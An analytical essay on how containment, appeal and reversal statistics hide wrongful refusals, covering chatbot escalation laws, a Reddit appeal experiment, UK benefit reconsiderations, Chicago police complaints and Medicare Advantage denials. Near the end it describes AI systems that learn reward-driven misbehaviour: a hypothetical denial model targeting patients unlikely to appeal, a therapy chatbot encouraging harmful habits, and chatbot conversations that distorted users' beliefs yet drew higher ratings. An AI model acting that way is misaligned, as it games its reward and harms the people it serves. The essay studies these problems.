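Companies that use chatbots have a measure that is easier to collect than agreement: the share of contacts that never reach a member of staff, known as the containment rate or deflection. Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation* describes it as the most common measure in customer service automation. That is weak evidence of how common it is, because the article also appeared on the site of CallMiner, a software vendor. In *US Government Tackles “Doom Loops” (But Risks Customer Service Chaos)*, a sceptical response to an earlier federal plan, the analyst firm Forrester accepts that some companies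 take deflection too far.

Containment counts a customer who gave up the same as one who got a refund. Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* reports that New York City's consumer agency has cited older research by Gartner, another analyst firm, in which chatbots resolved 17% of billing disputes and 58% of returns or cancellations. Suppose a chatbot with that 17% rate receives 1,000 billing disputes and keeps 600 away from staff. It has resolved at most 170, so at least 430 of the 600 customers counted as successes still have an unresolved dispute.

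The way companies pay for the software can add to the pressure. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, the software company Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that an AI agent starts and a human finishes. This spares clients from paying for failures, but Zendesk loses a fee whenever its software hands a customer over.

The number of customers who get stuck is disputed. Gartner's *Customer service and support leaders must dismantle service doom loops* (2024) reports that few customers are literally trapped by phone menus and chatbots, but many more feel trapped. Samuel Levine, who heads New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told journalists that companies have "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints" and that he expects AI to make this worse (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI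 customer service chatbots*).

### Rights to reach a person

Levine's department proposed rules on 20 October 2026 that would cover chatbots and automated phone systems. According to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*, a business without a specified route to a person would be presumed to be deceiving its customers unless it could show otherwise. The usual route would be a single step, such as a button or a voice command. If no one is free, the business could instead explain how to reach someone. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives 18 December as the deadline for comments, so the rules may still change. The rules would not apply to companies under federal jurisdiction, including airlines and national banks, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar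 los “bucles sin salida”* (2026).

A California law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to make a good-faith effort to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes if they ask for one, or to offer an appointment within one business day, according to National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*. Only public prosecutors can enforce it directly. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the time limit would push staff to end calls sooner to reach the next person in the queue, PYMNTS reports. If so, a target meant to protect customers would create its own Goodhart problem.

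Spain's customer service law allows bots but lets customers ask for a person at any point. Companies must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average, according to Garrigues' *The new customer service law reshapes consumer protection*. They have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to Cuatrecasas' *Impact of the new Customer Service Act* (2025). The EU-wide right is narrower. Since June 2026, people buying financial services online through a chatbot or automated adviser have been able to ask for human intervention. The purpose, according to a European Parliament summary, is to help them understand how the contract affects their finances, so the right concerns the sale more than any later complaint.

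These laws remove steps between a customer and a person, whereas some institutions deliberately add steps before an appeal. Adam Levitin, a Georgetown law professor quoted in National Law Review's account of the New York proposal, doubts that staff who must follow a script or lack authority will solve the problem. Steven Fulop, who leads a New York business group, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem, Infobae reports.

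New York's proposed record-keeping requirements would partly address this problem. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* notes that businesses would have to count the contacts their systems resolved without a transfer, and those from customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The figures would therefore include a customer who came back the next day because her refund never arrived. They would miss a customer who gave up, and the next person affected by the same fault. The logs would show whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or received other instructions, but not whether anyone corrected the charge.

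## Making appeals harder on Reddit and in British benefit decisions

Whether an extra step before an appeal does harm depends on who gives up because of it. A randomised experiment on Reddit comes closest to measuring this. The British government added a similar step for nearly all benefit claimants, without a comparison group, so its effect is harder to isolate.

A randomised experiment on Reddit comes closest to measuring the effect of making appeals harder. The British government made a similar change for nearly all benefit claimants, but without a comparison group, so the effect of that change is more difficult to isolate.

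### A form for banned users

The experiment took place in r/pics, a photo-sharing community with more than 29 million members. Its volunteer moderators can ban people permanently, and Reddit requires them to allow appeals. A banned user can appeal by replying to the ban message with a single sentence. A moderator may then spend a long time reading the user's history and asking questions, and some users reply with insults.

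*AppealMod* tested a bot that made users do more of this work. The bot answered a user's first message with a link to a form. Users had to paste in the reason for their ban, explain the broken rule in their own words, describe what led them to break it and say how they might behave differently. They also had to pick out which of five sample comments the community would allow. The bot hid their messages from the moderators until they submitted the form. People who finished it typically took less than five minutes. The moderators still made every decision.

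Between April and August 2022, 880 banned users appealed. The researchers assigned each of them at random to the ordinary process or to the form, without telling them about the experiment:

| | Ordinary appeal | Appeal with form |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 (100%) | 131 (30%) |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 (60%) | 105 (24%) |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 of 58 | 5 of 57 |
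| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 (11.0%) | 42 (9.5%) |
| 95% interval for the share granted | 8.0% to 13.9% | 6.8% to 12.2% |

A "toxic" appeal is one that an automatic classifier rated as probably rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion.

The moderators banned both groups in the same way, and users were randomly assigned to get the form, so the form caused the 70% drop in appeals. Judging only by the number of appeals, an observer would have concluded that the moderators had become much better at choosing whom to ban. But the reversal rate would have made their bans look about three times as unreliable, because moderators granted 32% of the appeals they saw through the form, compared with 11% under the ordinary process.

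### How many good appeals could have disappeared

The form clearly didn't discourage people at random. If it had, the 30% who finished it would have included only about 14 of the 48 users whom moderators would otherwise have let back in, but moderators granted 42 appeals. The researchers also trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from a user's first message alone whether moderators would grant the appeal. Users with better predicted chances finished the form more often. According to the fitted equation, about 26% of users with no chance would finish it, compared with 66% of users with an even chance, so about a third of those with an even chance would still give up.

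*AppealMod* reports that moderators granted "roughly the same number" of appeals in both groups, because chance could easily produce the difference between 48 and 42. But the form could also have caused a large loss of successful appeals. The share granted was 1.5 percentage points lower with the form, with a 95% interval from 5.5 points lower to 2.5 points higher. Among 442 users, 5.5 points is 24 appeals, or half of the successful appeals that the group would otherwise have had. The experiment would probably have detected a loss that large, but if the form had reduced successful appeals by a quarter, a study of this size would have missed it about seven times in ten.

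The form may also have helped some users win readmission while leading others with equally good cases to give up, and these effects may have cancelled out. The moderators said that the answers gave them context they could rarely get otherwise and helped them decide to lift bans. Under the ordinary process they left 40% of appeals unanswered, and some of those users might have succeeded if they had explained themselves.

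The number of granted appeals is also a poor guide to the number of wrongful bans. The moderators told the researchers that they favoured users who apologised and showed that they knew the rules, so many successful appeals probably came from people who had broken a rule and were sorry. The form has the same bias. One moderator said that a colleague may ban someone after missing a joke. Although she did nothing wrong, that user would have to explain which rule she broke and how she would behave differently, so she may well find the form harder to complete than a repentant rule-breaker would.

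Nobody checked whether the bans were correct. Of the 311 users who gave up, 52 had sent toxic messages. The experiment suggests a net loss of no more than about 24 people whom the moderators would have readmitted, but it sets no limit on the number of wrongly banned people whom they would have refused or ignored under either process. The paper's discussion describes the users who gave up as insincere or toxic, but its limitations section mentions that people whose first language isn't English may have struggled with the form. Even a toxic message is weak evidence that the ban was correct, since a mistaken ban can make people angry.

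The bot had archived the hidden messages, so the moderators could have narrowed the uncertainty with little work by judging a random sample of the 311 as ordinary appeals. If the form had prevented 24 successful appeals, about 8 in every 100 sampled messages would have persuaded them.

### Asking twice for a benefit

British benefit claimants used to challenge a decision with a single request. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, they sent their appeal to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which was expected to look at the decision again. If the DWP changed the decision in the claimant's favour, the appeal ended. If it didn't, the case went automatically to an independent tribunal.

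Since 2013, a claimant has had to ask the DWP for a "mandatory reconsideration" and wait for the answer before lodging an appeal with the tribunal herself. The rule applied to two new benefits from April 2013 and to the DWP's other benefits from 28 October. The stated aims were to settle disputes early and spare the tribunal unnecessary cases. The DWP was already supposed to look again at every appeal, so the main change was that a claimant's case now ended if she did nothing after a second refusal, whereas previously it had continued.

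Benefit and child support appeals fell by 72%, from 401,896 in the year to March 2014 to 112,119 in the following year, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunals and Gender Recognition Certificate Statistics Quarterly January to March 2015* (2015). Appeals about Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), which is for people too ill or disabled to work, fell by 81%. The share of hearings that claimants won rose from 41% in the first quarter of 2014 to 51% a year later.

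In the DWP's *Minister welcomes sharp fall in appeals against benefit decisions* (2014), Mike Penning, the minister for disabled people, said that "getting more decisions right the first time" avoids the need for long appeals. The success rate of appeals doesn't support that explanation for the fall. If the DWP had simply made fewer mistakes, a larger share of the remaining appeals would have been unfounded, and claimants would have won less often.

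One would expect a higher success rate if people with weaker cases were more likely to drop out, as on Reddit. But the benefit figures work out to far fewer successful appeals. The table below starts from 100 appeals in each case. For benefits, it applies the success rates at hearings in early 2014 and early 2015 to the appeals lodged in the two years, as though the tribunal had heard them all.

| | Reddit, ordinary appeal | Reddit, with form | Benefits, 2013/14 | Benefits, 2014/15 |
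|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals that reached a reviewer | 100 | 30 | 100 | 28 |
| Successful | 11 | 10 | 41 | 14 |
| Unsuccessful | 89 | 20 | 59 | 14 |

The extra step on Reddit and the one in the benefit system removed nearly equal shares of all appeals, and nearly equal shares of unsuccessful ones. The number of successful appeals hardly changed on Reddit but fell by about two thirds in the benefit system. A step that puts people off can remove more good cases where there are more of them to begin with, and benefit claimants were winning about two in five hearings in early 2014.

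### What else could explain the fall

The benefit figures compare one year with the next, and much else changed between them. Claimants who got their money at the reconsideration stage will account for some of the missing 27 successes per 100 appeals. That can't be the whole explanation, because the tribunal's earlier figures probably left out most cases the DWP had put right after an appeal. But the DWP says it contacted claimants earlier under the new system, explained the decision and invited more evidence, so its staff may have corrected more mistakes than before.

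There were also fewer decisions to appeal against. *Massive collapse in ESA appeal numbers* (2014), from the advice site Benefits and Work, attributes the fall partly to a huge backlog of assessments for ESA and for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the new disability benefit. Part of the fall was only a delay, since people waiting for a reconsideration couldn't yet appeal. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal and Gender Recognition Certificate Statistics Quarterly April to June 2015* (2015), there were 71% more appeals in that quarter than a year earlier.

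A backlog or delay reduces the number of appeals but doesn't obviously increase the share that claimants win. A change in the kinds of case could increase it, and PIP was replacing an older disability benefit at the time. Tribunals can also see evidence that the DWP never had, so a successful appeal doesn't always mean that the original decision was careless.

Appeals have never returned to their earlier level. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports 46,000 between April and June 2026, the most in any quarter since 2019/20 but less than half the 2013/14 quarterly average of about 100,000. Claimants won 60% of the hearings, and 67% of those about PIP. This pattern would appear if the rule were still discouraging mainly people with weak cases, but it would also appear if the department made more mistakes.

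The extra step also takes longer than it did on Reddit. Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* (2026) puts the average wait for a PIP reconsideration at 79 days, followed by 35 weeks for a tribunal. Someone who can't manage for 11 months without the money may have to give up a good case. Whether people keep appealing therefore depends partly on whether they have savings or someone to help them, as well as on the strength of their claims.

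### Whether staff had a target

Mandatory reconsideration might have filtered appeals fairly if reviewers had corrected the mistakes they saw. In 2017 the DWP answered a freedom of information request about how it measured reconsiderations. The Independent's *Department for Work and Pensions 'has outrageous target'* (2017) reports that staff had a "key performance indicator" that "80 per cent of the original decisions are to be upheld". They upheld 87.5% in the year to March 2017, according to Benefits and Work's *DWP staff expected to turn down 80% of mandatory reconsiderations*.

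The government denied that the 80% was a target. In a written answer to Parliament, republished as Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2017), the minister Sarah Newton said it was "an internal measurement only", which helped the DWP find areas where its first decisions might be poor. After a parliamentary committee raised the matter, the DWP said it would drop the measure. Disability Rights UK's *Victory for claimants as Government agrees to reform PIP & ESA process* still calls it a target.

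The DWP did use a figure of 80% to monitor performance. This doesn't establish that individual reviewers had a quota, and the figure alone can't explain why they upheld so many decisions. With 87.5% upheld, they could have overturned another 75 decisions in every 1,000 and still met it. In another written answer on Parallel Parliament, the government gives a rate of 81.9% for April to October 2017, much closer to 80%.

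The measure would have been a problem even without pressure on individual staff. Reviewers uphold most decisions when the original decisions are good, but also when they approve them without checking properly. The committee had heard from people who said that reconsiderations merely "rubber stamp" the original decision. A department that treats a high rate of upheld decisions as a sign of quality has no reason to check whether its reviews are careless, and its reviewers have no reason to overturn more decisions.

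The tribunal is an outside check, but only on cases that reach it. Benefits and Work says 63% of the claimants who went on to a hearing won. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a reconsideration, and the DWP changes 125 decisions and upholds 875. If 300 of those 875 people go on to a hearing (an invented number), 189 of them win and 575 people never appeal. If the people who stop would have won only a third as often as those who go on, about 121 of them have lost money they were entitled to. That is almost as many people as the reconsideration helped, and the records show their cases only as upheld decisions that nobody appealed.

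### What happened to police conduct in Chicago

In the complaint formula, making people less willing to object doesn't change the error rate. That may be too optimistic, because people who expect fewer complaints about their conduct may take less care. *Going the Extra Mile* (Ba, 2020) tested this on the Chicago police.

People could start a complaint against a Chicago police officer by phone, by mail or online. From the end of 2010, they also had to sign a sworn statement at the oversight agency's office. If they didn't, the agency closed the case as "not sustained", and nothing stayed on the officer's record. In December 2011, the office moved about five miles, from the South Side to the Near West Side. The old office was close to two subway lines, but only buses served the new one. The move lengthened the journey for some people and shortened it for others, and was unrelated to how officers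 behaved in their neighbourhoods.

Ba compared the same police patrol areas before and after the move, using 6,763 complaints from members of the public. He estimated the length of each journey by the distance from the incident to the office. An extra 3.6 miles reduced the share of people who signed by about 8.6% of its average level, or roughly 4 percentage points. The reduction was larger for complaints that officers had failed to help (16.3%) than for serious complaints that officers had violated people's rights, such as by using excessive force (6.2%).

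Complaints from more distant areas were more likely to succeed once signed, although the evidence for this is weak outside mostly Black areas. Ba also modeled what would happen without the signing rule, and estimated that the agency would investigate 37.6% more complaints about failure to help and uphold 8.1% more. By that estimate, most of the complaints that the rule stopped were weak, but the rule also stopped some that investigators would have upheld. For serious complaints, the model predicts that investigations would rise by 5.1% and the rate of upheld complaints would fall by 9.8%. This result is harder to accept, because adding 5.1% more cases could not lower the rate that much even if all of them failed.

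The Chicago data also cast doubt on the idea that people who make more effort have better cases. Ba estimates that Black complainants would give up twice as much time as others to complete a complaint. Yet investigators upheld 2.7% of their signed serious complaints, compared with 11.1% of those from Hispanic complainants and 30.4% of those from white complainants. Willingness to make an effort reflects how much a complaint matters to the person making it, but reviewers may judge the complaint by other standards, or unfairly.

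The evidence on officers' conduct is mixed. Citywide, distance had no statistically significant effect on the use of force. In mostly Hispanic areas, an extra 2.4 miles went with 13.7% more reports of force and 12% more injuries. In mostly Black areas, force and injuries during arrests became more common with distance, while white areas showed no clear change. When Ba repeated the analysis with an invented move in May 2011, the effects disappeared, which makes an existing trend a less likely explanation. But Ba tested four measures of force citywide and in three kinds of area, and with that many comparisons a few can look significant by chance.

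It is also unclear how officers would have known to behave differently. Ba argues that most officers and residents were unaware of the move, at least at first. This makes the comparison more reliable, because few people were reacting to the news, but it weakens the idea that officers used more force because they expected fewer complaints. They might have learned gradually, as fewer investigations followed their arrests. Testing that would require following individual officers before and after the move. Ba had no data on officers' workloads, or on encounters that never led to a complaint.

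## Health insurance denials that few patients appeal

American health insurers also make patients take an extra step to get a refusal corrected, and the best-documented example is Medicare Advantage. This is the privately run form of Medicare, the public insurance for people aged 65 and over, and it covers more than half of those eligible. The government pays insurers a fixed amount per member, so an insurer saves money when it refuses care. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval in advance, known as prior authorization, for at least some services, mostly expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy.

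The health policy research group KFF analysed 2024, the latest year with complete figures, in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior authorization requests (7.7%) in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials in whole or in part. These figures don't establish that most denials are wrong.

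### What share of denials is wrong

Call a denial wrong if an appeal would reverse it. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of those that insurers reverse, and e the share of the remaining denials that an appeal would have reversed:

wrong share = a × r + (1 − a) × e

Nobody knows what share of the unappealed denials were wrong, because they were never reviewed on appeal. If none of them was wrong, then 9.3% of all denials in 2024 were wrong (11.5% were appealed, and 80.7% of those were overturned). If all of them were wrong, the share is 97.8%. The number of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from about 380,000 to 4 million.

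The two limits are always 1 − a apart, here 88.5 percentage points, whatever the reversal rate. If insurers had reversed every appealed denial, the range would have been 11.5% to 100%. Only more appeals, or an independent check of denials that nobody appealed, can narrow it.

The denial rate can mislead too. UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8% of approval requests and Elevance only 4.2%, but Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth only 1.0. Both insurers therefore issued about 13 denials per 100 members. An insurer could lower its denial rate without denying fewer requests by requiring approval for routine services that it always approves.

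Newer figures reveal even less about errors. Under a federal rule, insurers had to publish their results for 2025 by the end of March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of appeals. These figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so they don't show whether the rates have changed since 2024. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals. Without it, *a* in the formula is unknown, and the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. An insurer that reports reversing 0% doesn't have to say whether anyone appealed. A rule proposed in 2026 would require insurers to publish the numbers as well as the percentages.

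### Care after a hospital stay

The Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services studied requests for care in specialised facilities after a hospital stay, using decisions from June 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the results by type of facility, along with the average payment for a stay under traditional Medicare in 2023. The last two columns apply the formula above to these results:

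| | Payment per stay | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals reversed | Wrong share of denials | Reversals per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% | 8.4 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% | 7.2 |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% | 2.1 |

Skilled nursing has by far the highest reversal rate. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concludes from it that insurers initially refused some members medically necessary care, and raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. But insurers reversed three to four times as many denials per 100 requests in the other two kinds of facility, because they denied a much larger share of requests there. A regulator who ranked services by reversal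 rate would put those two last.

People appealed more often when the care was more expensive, but those appeals succeeded less often. High stakes may lead people to appeal weak cases too, though admission rules also differ between facilities. Even people who won their appeals lost time, because the initial denials delayed care by five to six days on average.

### Why appealed denials may differ from the rest

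If people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, as they were on Reddit, e is lower than r and the true share of wrong denials is well below 81%. But who appeals also depends on things that don't make the unappealed denials more likely to be right. Many patients don't know that they can appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). A frail patient may need a relative or a hospital with spare staff to appeal for them, and a doctor may order a different treatment instead of appealing.

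The trend since 2019 suggests that many of the people who don't appeal would win. The share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while insurers reversed more than eight in ten appeals every year. If only the strongest cases had led to appeals in 2019, the additional ones should have been much weaker. But if insurers reversed 85% of appeals in 2019, they overturned 6.4 of every 100 denials on appeal that year, compared with 9.3 in 2024. About 2.9 of the 4 additional appeals therefore succeeded, or 73%. This estimate is rough because the denials themselves changed over those years.

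However, *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that the Inspector General found that 13% of Medicare Advantage denials met original Medicare's criteria. If 13% of denials were also wrong in 2024, and every reversal corrected an error, then 81% of appealed denials were wrong but only about 4% of unappealed ones. People would have to be remarkably good at choosing which denials to appeal, so it is more likely that many reversals don't correct an error in the first decision.

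KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents. Suppose a hospital requests a rehabilitation stay but leaves out the physiotherapist's assessment. The insurer refuses, the hospital appeals with the assessment attached, and the insurer approves. The refusal was reasonable given the file, although the patient needed the care all along. The formula would count this as a wrong denial, but an audit of the original file might not. The 13% and the 81% may therefore both be roughly right, because they measure different things.

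Insurers share responsibility for missing paperwork because they decide how to ask for it. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how UnitedHealthcare handled requests for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare's parent company owns naviHealth, a contractor that manages such care. In April 2022, naviHealth told staff who took requests by phone not to guide doctors' offices through the questions or supply answers, saying the aim was to admit the appropriate patients. About 15% of naviHealth's requests still came through a different online form. A naviHealth employee said the company's own form, which worked like a checklist, made follow-up questions much less likely.

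A failed appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right, either. The Los Angeles Times describes Amy Smith, a 57-year-old teacher with bile duct cancer, whose insurer, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas, repeatedly refused to cover a liver transplant. She won approval with help from Claimable, a company that uses AI to help write appeal letters. If such tools made appealing easier for everyone, the appeal rate *a* would rise and the range of possible error rates would shrink.

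Some denials prevent unnecessary care. Insurers defend approval requirements as a check on overtreatment, which may cost as much as $100 billion a year, and their trade association, AHIP, says its members are reducing these requirements. Traditional Medicare requires approval for far fewer services than Medicare Advantage, but it denied 22.9% of requests in 2024, about three times the Medicare Advantage rate. In 2022, people appealed 6.4% of traditional Medicare's denials and won 28.7% of the appeals. Traditional Medicare's requests are for services selected because of earlier overuse or fraud, so the comparison is weak evidence of which programme decides better.

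### Star ratings and the appeals they count

The government also uses complaints and appeals to judge insurers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, rates Medicare Advantage contracts from one to five stars each year. The ratings help people choose a plan and affect insurers' bonus payments. The latest ratings, published on 8 October 2026, will affect bonuses for 2028, according to CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2026). Contracts that include drug coverage are rated on up to 43 measures, which have included members' complaints about the plan, whether it decides appeals on time, and a measure called "Reviewing Appeals Decisions".

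If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the insurer's rating suffers when the reviewer disagrees with its decision. This gives insurers a good reason to wrongly deny fewer people. But an insurer can also protect its rating by granting the appeals it expects to lose before the reviewer.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials and receives 115 appeals, in line with the 2024 averages. It reverses 93 of them and sends the other 22 to the reviewer, who upholds 20 (an invented number), so the insurer scores 91%. If it had rejected all 115 appeals and the reviewer had reversed the same 93 denials and 2 others, it would have scored 17%. The rating rewards the insurer for reversing bad denials promptly, which is good for the 93 patients. But the 91% score is based on 22 of the 1,000 denials and does not reflect the 885 that nobody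 appealed.

KFF suggests that insurers that expect few appeals may prefer to reverse a denial on appeal rather than let an independent reviewer see it. This could explain the 95% reversal rate in skilled nursing, but KFF offers no evidence that any insurer did it for the sake of its rating. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse a larger share of appealed denials (67% in 2025) than insurers in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes (47%), or in the federal marketplace for individual insurance (43%), neither of which has automatic independent review. But their patients and services also differ. The Inspector General has suggested a more favourable explanation, that the prospect of independent review makes insurers look more carefully at appeals.

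The Senate report contains one clearer example of an insurer preparing denials to withstand appeals, though it concerns wording and not star ratings. In 2019 Humana, another large insurer, changed the templates its reviewers used to explain decisions. A lead medical director wrote that some of the changes would improve the company's ability "to uphold a denial on appeal". Better explanations can come from better reasoning, which would also help patients, but they can also make an unchanged decision harder to challenge.

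CMS is dropping both appeals measures from the 2029 ratings, according to CTeL's *Medicare Advantage (MA) Star Ratings*. Its rule of 2 April 2026 removed measures that CMS considered administrative or unhelpful to members in telling plans apart, including those about appeals and complaints, according to a summary by the American Hospital Association, AHA (2026). The law firm Reed Smith's *CMS makes structural changes to star ratings system for Medicare Advantage* adds that insurers had challenged the appeals measures as unfairly applied, and that CMS found performance on many of the removed measures very high. High scores are compatible with the Inspector General's findings, since an insurer can do well before the independent reviewer while reversing 95% of the skilled nursing denials that patients appeal.

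*CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) puts the additional payments to insurers from the whole overhaul at more than $18 billion over ten years. The overhaul also restored an older, more generous bonus system, so this total doesn't show how much money depended on the appeals measures.

Dropping the measures removes a score that insurers could protect without making better first decisions, but it also removes a penalty for rejecting good appeals. The independent reviewer will still be able to reverse denials. If KFF's suggestion is right, insurers should reject more appeals once the rating no longer counts the reviewer's verdicts, and the published reversal rate should fall without any improvement in the original decisions. That would be a useful test of the suggestion, although other rule changes at the same time could also affect the rate.

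In December 2024, the government proposed safeguards on insurers' use of AI and additional reporting requirements, but it left both out of the final rule in April 2025, according to a letter from Senator Richard Blumenthal to UnitedHealthcare (Blumenthal, 2025). Since January 2026, a separate rule from 2024 has given insurers seven days instead of fourteen to answer standard requests.

A bill in Congress would penalise insurers whose denials are overturned on appeal too often. This would create the opposite incentive to the star ratings. An insurer could avoid the penalty by wrongly denying fewer people or by rejecting more appeals.

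### Predicting who will appeal

In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss how AI and machine learning might predict appeals in naviHealth's cases, which would let the company act before the appeals arrived. The Senate subcommittee found emails about the meeting in the more than 280,000 pages of documents it obtained from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. One email gave the group's goal as "making the correct decision early in the process" and so avoiding appeals and reversals. The group had discussed collecting better clinical information at the start and using appeal data to "identify cases which may result in an appeal".

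According to an email summarising a second meeting, held on 9 January 2023, the company had seen many appeals and reversals in post-hospital care. The meeting ended with the question of whether machine learning could compare appealed cases with other requests and flag those likely to lead to an appeal. The aim was to find out what was driving the trend and how the clinical review could "change the outcome of the appeal". That could mean approving the right patients sooner or writing denials that are less likely to be overturned.

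The subcommittee inferred that UnitedHealthcare may have aimed its corrections at cases likely to be appealed "rather than wrongful denials generally". The emails support this possibility, but the goal stated in them was to make correct decisions. The report does not describe a finished model or any use of one.

The same prediction can serve either purpose. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 500 of them wrong. It receives 120 appeals and reverses 100, and a model correctly identifies those 100 cases in advance. The insurer could simply approve them. Or its staff could study them and find that 60 lacked an assessment that the form never asked for. If the same omission caused 60% of all the wrong denials, a new form would prevent 300 of them:

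| | At the start | Insurer approves the flagged cases | Insurer corrects the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 900 | 700 |
| Wrong denials | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| Appeals | 120 | 20 | 60 |
| Reversed on appeal | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Reversal rate | 83% | 0% | 67% |

Approving the flagged cases gives the insurer a perfect record, but 400 people still go without care they should have received. Correcting the form helps three times as many people but makes the insurer look careless.

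The insurer could also use the model to decide whom to refuse. If C is the cost of a stay, p the chance that the patient appeals and r the chance that she wins if she appeals, the insurer saves C × (1 − p × r) on average by refusing. With the skilled nursing figures of $16,000 and 95%, refusing a patient who is 90% likely to appeal saves about $2,300, and refusing one who is 5% likely to appeal saves about $15,200. The true savings are smaller, because the insurer may pay for cheaper care instead. Both patients have equally good cases, but the second may live alone, without a relative such as a daughter who is a nurse to help her appeal.

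A system could learn this rule without anyone choosing it, if its training rewarded savings and penalised reversed denials. It would behave like the therapy chatbot that encouraged harmful habits only in users who would reward it. The model's inputs matter. Missing documents and unusual diagnoses are features of the request, and can help staff find an error that affects other patients. A patient's age, language or history of complaints mainly predicts whether she will object. A model that estimates only whether an appeal would succeed is harder to misuse, though it must learn from cases that people appealed.

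### What is known about the insurers' systems

Nobody has shown publicly that any insurer has trained a system on appeals or their outcomes. The closest evidence is the UnitedHealthcare emails, which record an idea under discussion. But insurers do use predictive software, and some have judged it partly by what it costs them. According to the Senate report, when CVS tested a model for hospital admissions, a version built to "Maximize Approvals" threatened profits by approving too many cases the company thought it should deny.

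Most of the controversy concerns nH Predict, a naviHealth algorithm that uses the records of similar patients to estimate how much care a patient will need. The report describes a patient admitted to a skilled nursing facility in June 2019. The algorithm appears to have predicted 16.6 days of care, and the patient's lawyer says naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day. One case doesn't show how often staff followed the algorithm's predictions. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed that care, but the company also changed many other things in those years.

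UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide whether to admit patients to facilities, and that any suggestion otherwise in an internal presentation was a mistake. It has also said only human reviewers can issue final denials. Its replies printed in the Senate report do not address the plan to predict appeals. The subcommittee accepted that humans formally made the final decisions, but described ways the company may have pressed them to follow the software. Human review protects patients less if reviewers expect trouble for disagreeing with a prediction.

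After the report, Blumenthal asked UnitedHealthcare in October 2025 whether its policy still barred AI from making final denials. He and Senator Josh Hawley asked again in a July 2026 letter (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026), noting that the company had reversed 99.7% of appealed skilled nursing denials. They also requested its records on appeals, complaints about its use of AI, and the number of patients it denied again after they won an appeal. The number of repeat denials would show whether patients who win an appeal get the care they sought or only a few more days of it.

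Patients and families sued in federal court in Minnesota in 2023, alleging that UnitedHealthcare used naviHealth's tool to cut off rehabilitation they still needed. InsuranceNewsNet's *Senators press healthcare insurers over denials* reports that in March Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed the plaintiffs to seek documents going back to 2017, partly because of the rise in denials that the Senate report described. That period includes the two meetings about predicting appeals, so the documents may show whether UnitedHealthcare pursued the idea further.

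## Claude users' ratings and the weakening of their own judgement

People who ask a chatbot about their marriage or their health can accept a wrong answer without ever learning that it was wrong, so they see no reason to object. Patients whose insurer refuses to pay for care at least know about the refusal, even if they never appeal. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this problem in about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week of December 2025. Claude seemed likely to distort someone's beliefs or take over their decisions in few of these conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with this risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

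Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and Claude models did the classifying, so the company was using its own product to help evaluate that product.

### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

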